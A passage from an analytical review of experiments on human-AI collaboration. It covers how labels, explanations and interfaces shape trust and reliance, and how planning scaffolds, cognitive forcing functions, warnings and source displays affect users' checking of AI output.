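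The other experiment, with 485 undergraduates, compared the labels "teammate" and "support". The teammate label raised the perceived agency of an AI newcomer from 4.35 to 4.68 out of seven, or about 0.27 standard deviations, though the confidence interval just included zero. It made no detectable difference for a human newcomer. In both experiments the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained had read the description carefully, so the label may have less effect on staff who skim an announcement. Neither experiment measured how much participants relied on the AI or checked its work.

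A label such as "teammate" may suggest several things about an AI, including that it acts autonomously and that it is sentient. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) separated these two and found that, on average, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did. Two labels that make an AI seem equally independent could therefore have different effects if only one of them suggests that it has feelings.

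### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested longer descriptions and later measured behaviour too. In a preregistered experiment, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of three short videos or no video. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video covered everyday uses, and the companion video presented language models as social partners that might genuinely connect with people. Participants then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

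The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of seven, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But trust in the models' output was lowest after the companion video (4.31) and highest after the tool video (4.77), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In *What's in a Name?*, by contrast, perceiving more of a mind was associated with more trust. The results may differ because a teammate has a job to do, whereas people may value a companion for sympathy rather than accurate answers.

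The videos also affected how people judged themselves. Those who watched the tool video rated their confidence in getting a language model to do what they wanted at 5.39, compared with 4.70 for those who saw no video. The tool video may have taught them something useful, but nobody had practised, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their skill improved. Watching a video also made people more confident in their judgements about the models' mental capacities, although those judgements differed depending on the video.

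Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task after the video. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one self-contradictory answer said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

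Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The rate ranged from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the machine video did reduce agreement with the self-contradictory answers, to 57% compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. Each person saw four such answers, so the reduction is one fewer accepted answer for every three or four people.

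Chen and colleagues conclude that the machine video may encourage scepticism. In this experiment, however, scepticism about contradictions couldn't by itself make people more accurate, because self-contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. Contradictions are probably a better warning sign outside the laboratory. People can notice a contradiction just by reading the answer closely, so noticing one doesn't amount to checking the answer. Agreement with Theta also overstates reliance on it, because someone who ignored Theta and guessed would still agree with it half the time.

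### Explaining how a writing assistant works

The machine video gave people a better mental model of the AI; that is, they better understood how it works and how to use it. Safety research on other machines has found that such understanding helps people intervene. For example, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better able to override it when it is unsafe. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, investigated whether understanding an AI writing assistant would help people deal with its errors.

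Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing assistants each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five continuations, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions, and they later did better on questions about how it worked.

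The people who understood the system better made more errors, although Rismani and colleagues had expected them to make fewer. This group's finished letters needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly (*d* = 0.67, a moderate difference), and the group had accepted more flawed suggestions per word. They also found the assistant easier to use. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions about equally often, and the researchers rated their letters as similar in overall quality.

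Understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much, though the study didn't measure trust separately. Their mental model may also have been accurate but unhelpful for this task. A language model that predicts likely words will usually produce correct spelling and grammar, so someone who understands this has little reason to look for the mistakes that Rismani and colleagues had planted, though she has good reason to doubt the model's facts. This could explain why the machine video made people more sceptical of Theta while the longer video made them less careful with the writing assistant.

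The result is also less secure than Chen and colleagues' finding. In a pilot with eight people, those who received the fuller explanation accepted proportionally fewer flawed suggestions, the opposite of the main result. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who watched the longer one. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language explained which suggestions people accepted, but it could still have affected the Grammarly results, which include mistakes the writers made themselves. The longer video may also have left people more tired.

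Of the experiments on descriptions, this one comes closest to measuring whether participants checked the suggestions, because they could compare each one with what they knew of English. However, it recorded only the mistakes that got through, not whether anyone had looked for them. Most participants had noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so knowing that suggestions could be wrong wasn't enough to prevent every mistake.

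### Describing an AI's values

An assistant's suggestions can also be correct but unsuited to the writer. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use fewer suggestions if they first saw what the AI supposedly valued. They had 149 people in India and the United States write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite festival, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue each sentence. They measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

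The researchers had described the AI's values by repeatedly asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as religion and the importance of family. Participants in three of the four groups saw a chart of the answers. On average, the AI supplied 36% of the text in the group that didn't see the chart and 24% in the group that saw it and started writing straight away (*d* = 0.40). The paper's headline figure, a 20% fall in reliance, is an average over all three groups that saw the chart, but the other two did not differ significantly from the group that didn't see it.

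The one significant result comes from comparing two groups that differed in more than whether they saw a chart. People who saw no chart answered 15 questions about their own values just before writing, while the group with the significant result answered the same questions afterwards. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the same chart as the group with the significant result. Comparing this group with the people who saw no chart is a better test, and its fall in reliance was not significant.

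The statistical test also counted each person's two texts as separate observations, giving it 156 degrees of freedom for 79 people. Someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably accept many in the next. If the correlation between a person's two texts were 0.5, the result would no longer meet Gao and colleagues' threshold.

AI supplied 44% of the text for Indian participants and 18% for Americans, a gap about twice as large as the chart's apparent effect. The study didn't measure trust or checking. Lower reliance on AI also doesn't mean better judgement here, because there is no established right amount of AI text for an essay about a favourite festival. The group with the significant result may have written more personally, since 60% of its texts included specific stories or reasons, compared with 39% in the group without a chart.

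### Roles suggested by an interface

People can also infer an AI's role from how it presents information, even when the role isn't labelled. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 students on an online MBA programme to choose a pair of headphones. They all saw the same products, presented as ordinary search results, an AI-generated summary or a conversation with a chatbot. The students then picked words for the system's role from a list, and the researchers used these answers to sort the students into three groups.

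The tool group included 48% of the students who saw ordinary search results and 21% of those who saw the chatbot conversation. The advisor group included 17% and 31%, respectively. The association between interface and role was modest (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.17). Many students saw the system in more than one role. Everyone in the advisor group also called the system an assistant, and 78% of the assistant group also called it a tool.

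Liu and colleagues measured the students' confidence in their choice and their intention to buy. In the tool and assistant groups, students who felt more in control were more confident, but in the advisor group this link was not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may give up some control to an advisor, which would matter for the AI as consultant. But a direct comparison found no detectable difference between the groups. The advisor group was also the smallest, so a link of the same size would be hardest to detect there.

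The students looked at static pages and couldn't ask the chatbot anything. The experiment didn't measure trust in the AI, reliance or checking. Choosing headphones has no right answer, so it also couldn't test whether the students' confidence was justified. It does show that two people can look at the same interface and perceive the AI's role differently.

### Who assigns the work

The experiments in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) varied who could hand work to whom, which descriptions and interfaces leave largely unchanged. People and an AI classified items, and the AI was more accurate when each worked alone. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI could pass items to people, but not when people could pass items to the AI.

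In a 2019 working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the researchers attributed people's poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge (knowledge of what one knows). People could not correctly assess their own ability, so they could not choose well which items to hand over. The paper contrasts this lack, which people are unaware of, with reluctance to use AI, which they may notice.

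An invented example shows how much this can matter. The finance manager and an AI have to sort 100 invoices by department. Alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The AI is right on 95% of the 70 ordinary invoices but only 45% of the 30 unusual ones. She is right on 70% of each kind.

| Who does what | Correct invoices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The AI sorts all of them | 80 |
| The AI keeps the ordinary invoices and gives her the odd ones | 87.5 |
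| She gives the AI 30 invoices picked at random | 73 |
| She gives the AI exactly the 30 she would get wrong | 94 |

The last row covers the case where the AI is right on 80% of the invoices she would get wrong. She would then assign the work better than the AI would, but only if she knew which of her answers to doubt, as Ruth did and Omar didn't. Without metacognitive sensitivity, she would do better to give the AI every invoice. The AI can improve on its own score only if it recognises the odd invoices.

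These experiments are the closest evidence on AI as a manager, since the AI assigned work and people carried it out. But the AI assigned individual items within a task the researchers set, whereas an AI manager at work might also choose the goals and deadlines. The main finding concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people would question an unreasonable assignment. The experiments also predate today's AI assistants, and no known study has repeated the comparison with a language model, which might be better or worse at predicting its own errors.

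Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 chess players share each move with an AI in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. One partner, the "brain", named the type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", chose the move. The AI was a chess engine, not a language model, and played like an intermediate human player. The players could choose their role before every move, and they made more than 1,100 such choices.

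Participants usually kept the role they already had. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control, although the AI made half of the decision whichever role they had. Their preferences also depended on how good they thought the AI was and which part of the decision seemed harder. Their moves tended to be worse after a switch, but this doesn't show that switching harmed their play, because they may have switched when the position was difficult.

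The "hand" resembles an employee with an AI manager, except that the player could not refuse the instruction. If the AI named the knight, the player had to move a knight, even if every knight move was bad. The study therefore can't show whether people would challenge an AI manager if they could. Nargund and colleagues also let players choose their roles instead of assigning them at random, so the roles' effects can't be separated from the players' reasons for choosing them.

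No known experiment on the AI as consultant keeps the output the same and varies only whether the AI advises or decides. Researchers could run one with contracts like the finance manager's, giving two groups of managers the same notice dates, some of them wrong. In one group, the AI would suggest a date and the manager would enter her own. In the other, the AI would enter the date and the manager could overrule it. The researchers could then compare how often managers opened the contract and how many wrong dates they corrected.

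### Why a description can change attitudes but not behaviour

The studies of descriptions and interfaces measured different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate of what a role does.

| Study | What differed | Trust | Reliance or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris-Watson and colleagues | "Teammate" or "tool" | Small indirect increases for "teammate" | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine, tool or companion video | 0.4 standard deviations higher after the tool video than the companion video | No overall difference; about 7 points less agreement with self-contradictory answers after the machine video |
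| Rismani and colleagues | Whether a video explained how the assistant works | Not measured | More errors in the letters of people who received the explanation (*d* = 0.67) |
| Gao and colleagues | A chart of the AI's values | Not measured | Less AI text in one of three groups (*d* = 0.40) |
| Liu and colleagues | Search results, summary or chatbot | Not measured | Not measured |

Chen and colleagues found the clearest contrast between attitudes and behaviour. The tool video led to more trust than the companion video, but people relied on Theta about equally after either one. The first experiment measured trust and the second measured reliance, with different participants, so the results don't prove that the same people changed their attitude but not their behaviour. That could still happen, for several reasons.

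A user may not accept the description, in which case role framing doesn't change role perception. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* makes a similar distinction between cues, such as role labels, and the human qualities that users attribute to an AI.

Once people read an answer, its content may also matter more than what they heard about the system beforehand. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones, a 23-point gap that is about ten times the largest difference between any two videos.

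Trust may also have had little opportunity to affect the decision. The questions were difficult, and participants had only Theta's answer and their own knowledge to go on. Someone who trusted Theta a little less still had to choose an answer, and Theta's might still have seemed the better guess. Participants could have expressed doubt more easily if they had been able to look up the answer or leave the question blank.

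Even where checking is possible, a change in trust affects behaviour only if it takes the user across the threshold for checking. In the simple model, the finance manager's threshold for checking notice dates was an error rate of about 4.2%. If a label lowers her estimate of the error rate from 10% to 6%, she may report more trust but should still check. If it lowers her estimate from 5% to 4%, she should stop checking. A label could therefore shift everyone's attitude by a similar amount but change the behaviour of only the few people who were close to the threshold.

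### Labels and experience

People's views of a system depend on what they learn by using it as well as on any label they read once. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked some participants about language models' mental capacities before they used Theta's answers and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities were 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it. Ratings were also lower after the task among those who had watched the tool video, but they did not detectably differ across all participants together. The analysis was exploratory. Theta was also deliberately unreliable, and a better system might have had the opposite effect.

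*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, likewise finds that whether people see an AI as a teammate or a tool changes with experience and with how responsibility is divided. In one study it describes, the AI's relative influence declined as people got better at the task. People also accept more autonomy from an AI once they have seen what it can do and know that they can override it.

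We can roughly estimate how quickly experience might outweigh a label. Suppose one manager reads that ALEX-3 is an experienced AI employee and expects 4% of its notice dates to be wrong, while her colleague reads that it is a new tool and expects 8%. Each holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 25 dates, with one error for the first manager and two for the second. Each then checks 100 dates against the contracts and finds eight errors. The first manager's estimate becomes 9/125, or 7.2%, and her colleague's becomes 10/125, or 8%. The difference due to the label has shrunk from four percentage points to 0.8.

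This works only if they find out which dates were wrong. In the simple model, the colleague who expects 8% would check the dates, but the manager wouldn't, because 4% is just below the threshold. A label is therefore most likely to last where people stop checking because of it. An employer can also repeat a label in meetings and on the organisation chart, which a single line at the start of an experiment can't reproduce.

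## Experiments on support: interfaces that help people plan and check

An employer who wants people to work better with an AI can change the interface instead of the AI's label. A metacognitive scaffold is a part of an interface that prompts users to plan, state their goals or assess their own judgement. Other designs make users think before they accept an answer, or give them more evidence to judge it by.

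### Planning a brief before the AI writes it

In an experiment published in 2026, Kewenig and colleagues tested a planning scaffold that asked users to work out what they wanted and to divide up the task, because in theory users struggle with both. Each of the 297 US workers in the experiment wrote two professional briefs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.3, so they were managing the AI's work. Everyone had a chat window beside an editable document. A randomly chosen 153 also had the scaffold for the first brief, and nobody had it for the second.

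In one of the two tasks, the participant played a policy analyst advising a city on whether its employees should work a four-day week. With invented answers, the scaffold would work like this:

1. The writer types a request, such as "Write a proposal on a four-day week for city staff".
2. Instead of a draft, she gets a panel of fields for her message, her reader, what she wants the reader to do, her main objective and how much depth she wants. She enters that the city should test the idea first, and that she wants the council to approve a six-month trial.
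3. A second panel offers ways to analyse the question, an outline and issues to address. She chooses to compare costs, removes a section on the history of the working week, and adds the question of who will answer emergency calls on Fridays.
4. The AI writes a draft based on these choices, which she can edit or discuss in the chat.

The system generated the panels from each writer's request, so a different request would produce different options. The control group could have typed the same information into the chat, but nothing prompted them to.

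| | First brief, with the scaffold or without | Second brief, no scaffold for either group |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 4 | 0.089 higher with the scaffold (*g* = 0.29) | 0.070 higher for those who had used it (*g* = 0.21) |
| Average time | 27.8 minutes with, 16.4 without | 10.8 and 10.6 minutes |
| Cognitive load, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 with, 3.96 without | 4.08 and 3.93 |
| Correct recall of the topic three days later | 65% with, 46% without | 54% and 38% |

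The gain in quality was small. The score is an average of seven criteria, so a gain of 0.089 is equivalent to about 0.6 of a point on one criterion. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen brief written with the scaffold would score higher than one written without it about 58% of the time. The figure for the second brief is 56%.

The scaffold added about eleven and a half minutes to the first task. When Kewenig and colleagues adjusted for time, the difference in quality hardly changed, and they conclude that the extra time does not explain it. The adjustment can't rule out that explanation, because some people take longer when the work is going badly, which could hide a benefit of spending more time. The second brief is better evidence for their conclusion, since the scaffold group spent no longer on it but still did slightly better.

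The scaffold group also wrote more detailed prompts for the second brief. A language model scored each person's prompts out of 39 for how clearly they stated goals and divided up the task. People who had used the scaffold averaged 14.4, and the control group averaged 11.1. Anyone who had pasted in a large part of the task instructions scored zero, including 37% of the scaffold group and 44% of the control group. Without them, the averages work out to about 22.8 and 19.7.

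Kewenig and colleagues call this pasting of the instructions "overreliance on AI in its most complete form". Some of it may have been sensible, because it gave the AI information about the scenario and the reader. Someone who pasted in the instructions and then added detailed requests of her own would also have scored zero.

People with the scaffold rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also found prompting the AI and keeping track of ideas each about a point more demanding on a ten-point scale, although the scaffold was meant to help with both. In the comments, which the researchers didn't analyse systematically, some people wanted more time to learn the tool. Others found it hard to choose between goals such as being persuasive and appealing to emotion.

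### Better thinking or better instructions?

Kewenig and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, as the main judge of quality. Its first scores were sensitive to layout, and the scaffold group's briefs had more headings, so they removed the formatting and scored the text again. They also had people rate some of the briefs with the formatting left in. In the 107 briefs used for comparison, human raters scored the scaffold group higher by 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. GPT-5.4 found differences of only 0.07 in the same briefs, and neither was statistically significant.

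Human raters may have been responding partly to the headings. They saw the largest improvement in feasibility, which includes whether a brief sets out steps, a timeline and measures of success. GPT-5.4 also used a narrower range of scores than the human raters did, which would shrink any difference. Both sets of ratings suggest that the scaffold helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The reason the scaffold helped is harder to identify, because it made people plan but also suggested ideas and gave the AI fuller instructions. To separate these effects, researchers could add a group for whom the AI fills in both panels and then writes the draft. If those briefs were just as good, the person's own planning would not explain the improvement.

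The second brief partly answers this objection, because neither group had panels for instructing the AI while working on it. But both briefs were about working arrangements, first a four-day week and then the launch of a hybrid-work scheme. A writer who had seen a trial period and a timeline suggested for the four-day week could ask for them again without having become any better at planning.

People's own reports give little evidence that the scaffold broadly improved metacognition. Only one of 13 questions about goals, planning and checking showed a reliable difference. People with the scaffold were more likely to say they had broken the task into smaller steps, which the interface had made them do. The researchers asked people how successful they had been, but used the answers as part of the load score instead of comparing them with the quality of the briefs, so the experiment doesn't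 show whether the scaffold reduced the kind of overconfidence found in other experiments.

The recall result is also weak. Only 159 people returned three days later, and their answers counted as correct if they named the topic of either brief. The scaffold group had spent much longer on the first brief's topic, which may alone explain why more of them remembered it. The confidence intervals are very wide, with the odds of recalling the first topic anywhere from 1.2 to 21 times as high for the scaffold group.

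Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, so readers can't tell which outcomes and analyses they had chosen beforehand. This matters more because several results, including the one for the second brief's quality (*P* = 0.037), only just pass the usual threshold for significance. A preregistered repeat with two unrelated tasks would be a much stronger test of whether the benefit carries over.

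### Making people think before they accept an answer

Planning helps users instruct the AI, but they still have to judge what it produces. One way to support that judgement is to use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision and make people think analytically. The approach comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to question their first impressions.

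Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice before today's chatbots existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI acted as a consultant, suggesting replacements and explaining them. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice.

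People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better without the AI. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so forcing may help least for the people least inclined to check.

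Deciding before seeing an AI's answer gives people a view of their own, but they may soon give it up. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each made 20 decisions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%), about the same rate at which they corrected their own wrong answers when the AI was right (200 of 481 cases, or 42%). The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

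With a long document, the user usually has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to think about how the AI had approached the work. The 214 participants reviewed five plans by GPT-4o and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing essential step in a plan for rewriting council minutes.

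One group had to pick a step in each plan and say what the AI had assumed when it included that step. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers compared that feedback with the planted faults.

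People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the direct comparison with the control group doesn't establish that it was better than no question.

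A second analysis of accuracy, which allows for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simple averages. It gives people asked about assumptions less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. It also suggests that people were more accurate on the faulty plans, again the reverse of the averages. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate answers as accurate ones, and the assumptions question would then have been better than no question. The paper does not discuss this possibility, so the result needs confirming.

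The interviews suggest how such questions might help. Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other people work with and without the questions. Some who had skipped the plan went back to it, and many answered the questions by checking the source material. The question about assumptions helped one participant, who was unsure where to start checking, notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the material.

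### Warnings, confidence displays and sources

An interface can also tell people when an answer may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several ways of doing this in a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

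- plain advice
- advice with a warning not to rely on it too much
- advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted
- guidance that didn't state the answer directly, so people had to work it out.

All three alternatives to plain advice reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people reject more good advice. Suppose the AI and the finance manager disagree about 20 notice dates, and each is right about ten. If a warning makes her reject three more of the AI's wrong dates and three more of its right ones, her over-reliance has fallen but she has just as many correct dates as before. Only the warning made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the two logic problems, so the finding may not apply to other logic problems.

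Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the AI. This may be because it marks the model's uncertainty about which word to use, not about whether a claim is true. For example, if the model gave "post the letter" and "send the letter" similar probabilities, the verb would be highlighted, while a wrong date in the same sentence might not be. Users would have to understand this to interpret the highlighting.

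A percentage for the whole answer is easier to interpret. In Chen, Luo and Sra's study, people who could see the AI's confidence beside their own became more accurate (*p* = 0.004), while people who had to answer questions generated by the AI did not (*p* = 0.30). The researchers suggest that simple cues helped because they gave people less information to process. The evidence is thin, because each group had only 18 people and the study didn't directly compare the two kinds of support. Participants were also considering each question for the third time when they received this support. The paper's summary says that text explanations improved performance, but its detailed results report no significant improvement.

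A confidence display is useful only if the AI has some metacognitive sensitivity. A display that showed 85% beside every answer would help the user no more than Omar's ratings helped him.

When an AI shows its sources, users can check its answers themselves. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 42 designers of websites and apps, many of whom worried that they couldn't verify what an AI told them. The researchers then built a prototype that based its answers on retrieved documents and displayed the sources. Twenty practitioners tried it and reported more trust, easier verification and faster decisions.

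Those reports don't show that people caught more errors. A visible source makes an answer easier to check, but it may also make the answer look so trustworthy that people don't open the source. Buçinca and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations, which people can take as a sign that the AI is competent without examining their content. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could attach real sources to some false claims and record how often people open the sources and notice that they don't support the claims.

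### When the better tool feels worse

These experiments present designers with a dilemma because help with metacognition often requires more of it, at least at first, and users notice the effort sooner than the benefit. The finance manager would know that a planning panel had delayed her draft by ten minutes, but not how the report would have turned out without it.

Kewenig and colleagues compare their result with "desirable difficulties" in education, where students can learn more from demanding lessons but feel they have learned less. They argue that AI tools should include some "productive friction" and show users its value. Otherwise, people may switch off a tool that improves their work. By the same reasoning, a company that chose its AI tools by user ratings alone could end up with the least helpful ones.

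But low ratings don't prove that people are wrong about what they need. At £40 an hour, the rate implied by the earlier cost of a check, eleven and a half minutes of the finance manager's time cost about £7.70. That is worth paying for a slightly better proposal to the board, but not for a note about parking. The scaffold would easily be worth the time if one session led to better prompts for months, but the experiment followed people only to their next task in the same session.

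Kewenig and colleagues also did not ask anyone to choose between the two interfaces. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, 12 people tried both questions and a version without them. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no question. Two wanted to do without the questions in everyday tools. These participants were paid for the full hour, so they lost little by spending time on extra thinking. Someone with a deadline might have chosen differently.

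In the main experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, groups with and without questions reported similar overall load, so a forcing function doesn't have to feel burdensome. People rated both questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination wasn't detectably better at reducing over-reliance. They may have taken more questions as a sign of more thorough support.

### Reducing the demand instead

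Designers could avoid part of the dilemma by making the AI's work easier to judge. For a budget report, a program could compare all 300 figures with the ledger and list those that differ. The finance manager would no longer have to decide which figures to doubt or stay attentive through hundreds of correct ones. She could spend that time on the forecast and the summary, which she can't check against the ledger.

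Where software can't do the check, it could still help her choose what to check. Suppose the AI gives notice dates for 100 contracts and marks 20 of them as doubtful. Of the doubtful dates, 17% are wrong, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall error rate is still 5%. With the other starting values from the simple model of checking, the results would be:

| What she checks | Time | Expected benefit minus cost |
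|---|---|---|
| All 100 dates | 20 hours | £160 |
| Only the 20 doubtful dates | 4 hours | £493 |

She saves time and gains more because the dates the AI marks as doubtful are more likely to be wrong. If it had marked 20 dates at random, checking them would have been worth only £32. An employer should therefore test the markings against known answers before relying on them, as the lawyers tested the dates.

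Clearer output could also make it easier to understand what the AI did. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote a possible assumption for each step, and participants had to pick it out from a set of options. An interface could instead display such assumptions, for example that the AI had counted train fares as travel but hotel bills as conferences. The manager would quickly see if this was wrong. But she could ignore the list, unlike a forcing function, and the list might omit the assumption that mattered.

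If the program always finds the errors in the figures, the manager gets less practice at finding them herself, which is Bainbridge's old concern about automation. However clear the report is, she also still has to decide what she wants from it, such as whether the board needs a forecast or a decision about spending. A scaffold that prompts her to decide this before the AI starts may keep her from carefully checking the wrong report.

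None of these experiments compares prompting people to think with making the AI's output easier to check. Researchers could give two groups of finance managers the same report with the same planted errors, then ask one group about the AI's assumptions and give the other links from each figure to the ledger. They should measure the errors found, the correct figures rejected and the time spent before asking which version people would rather use.
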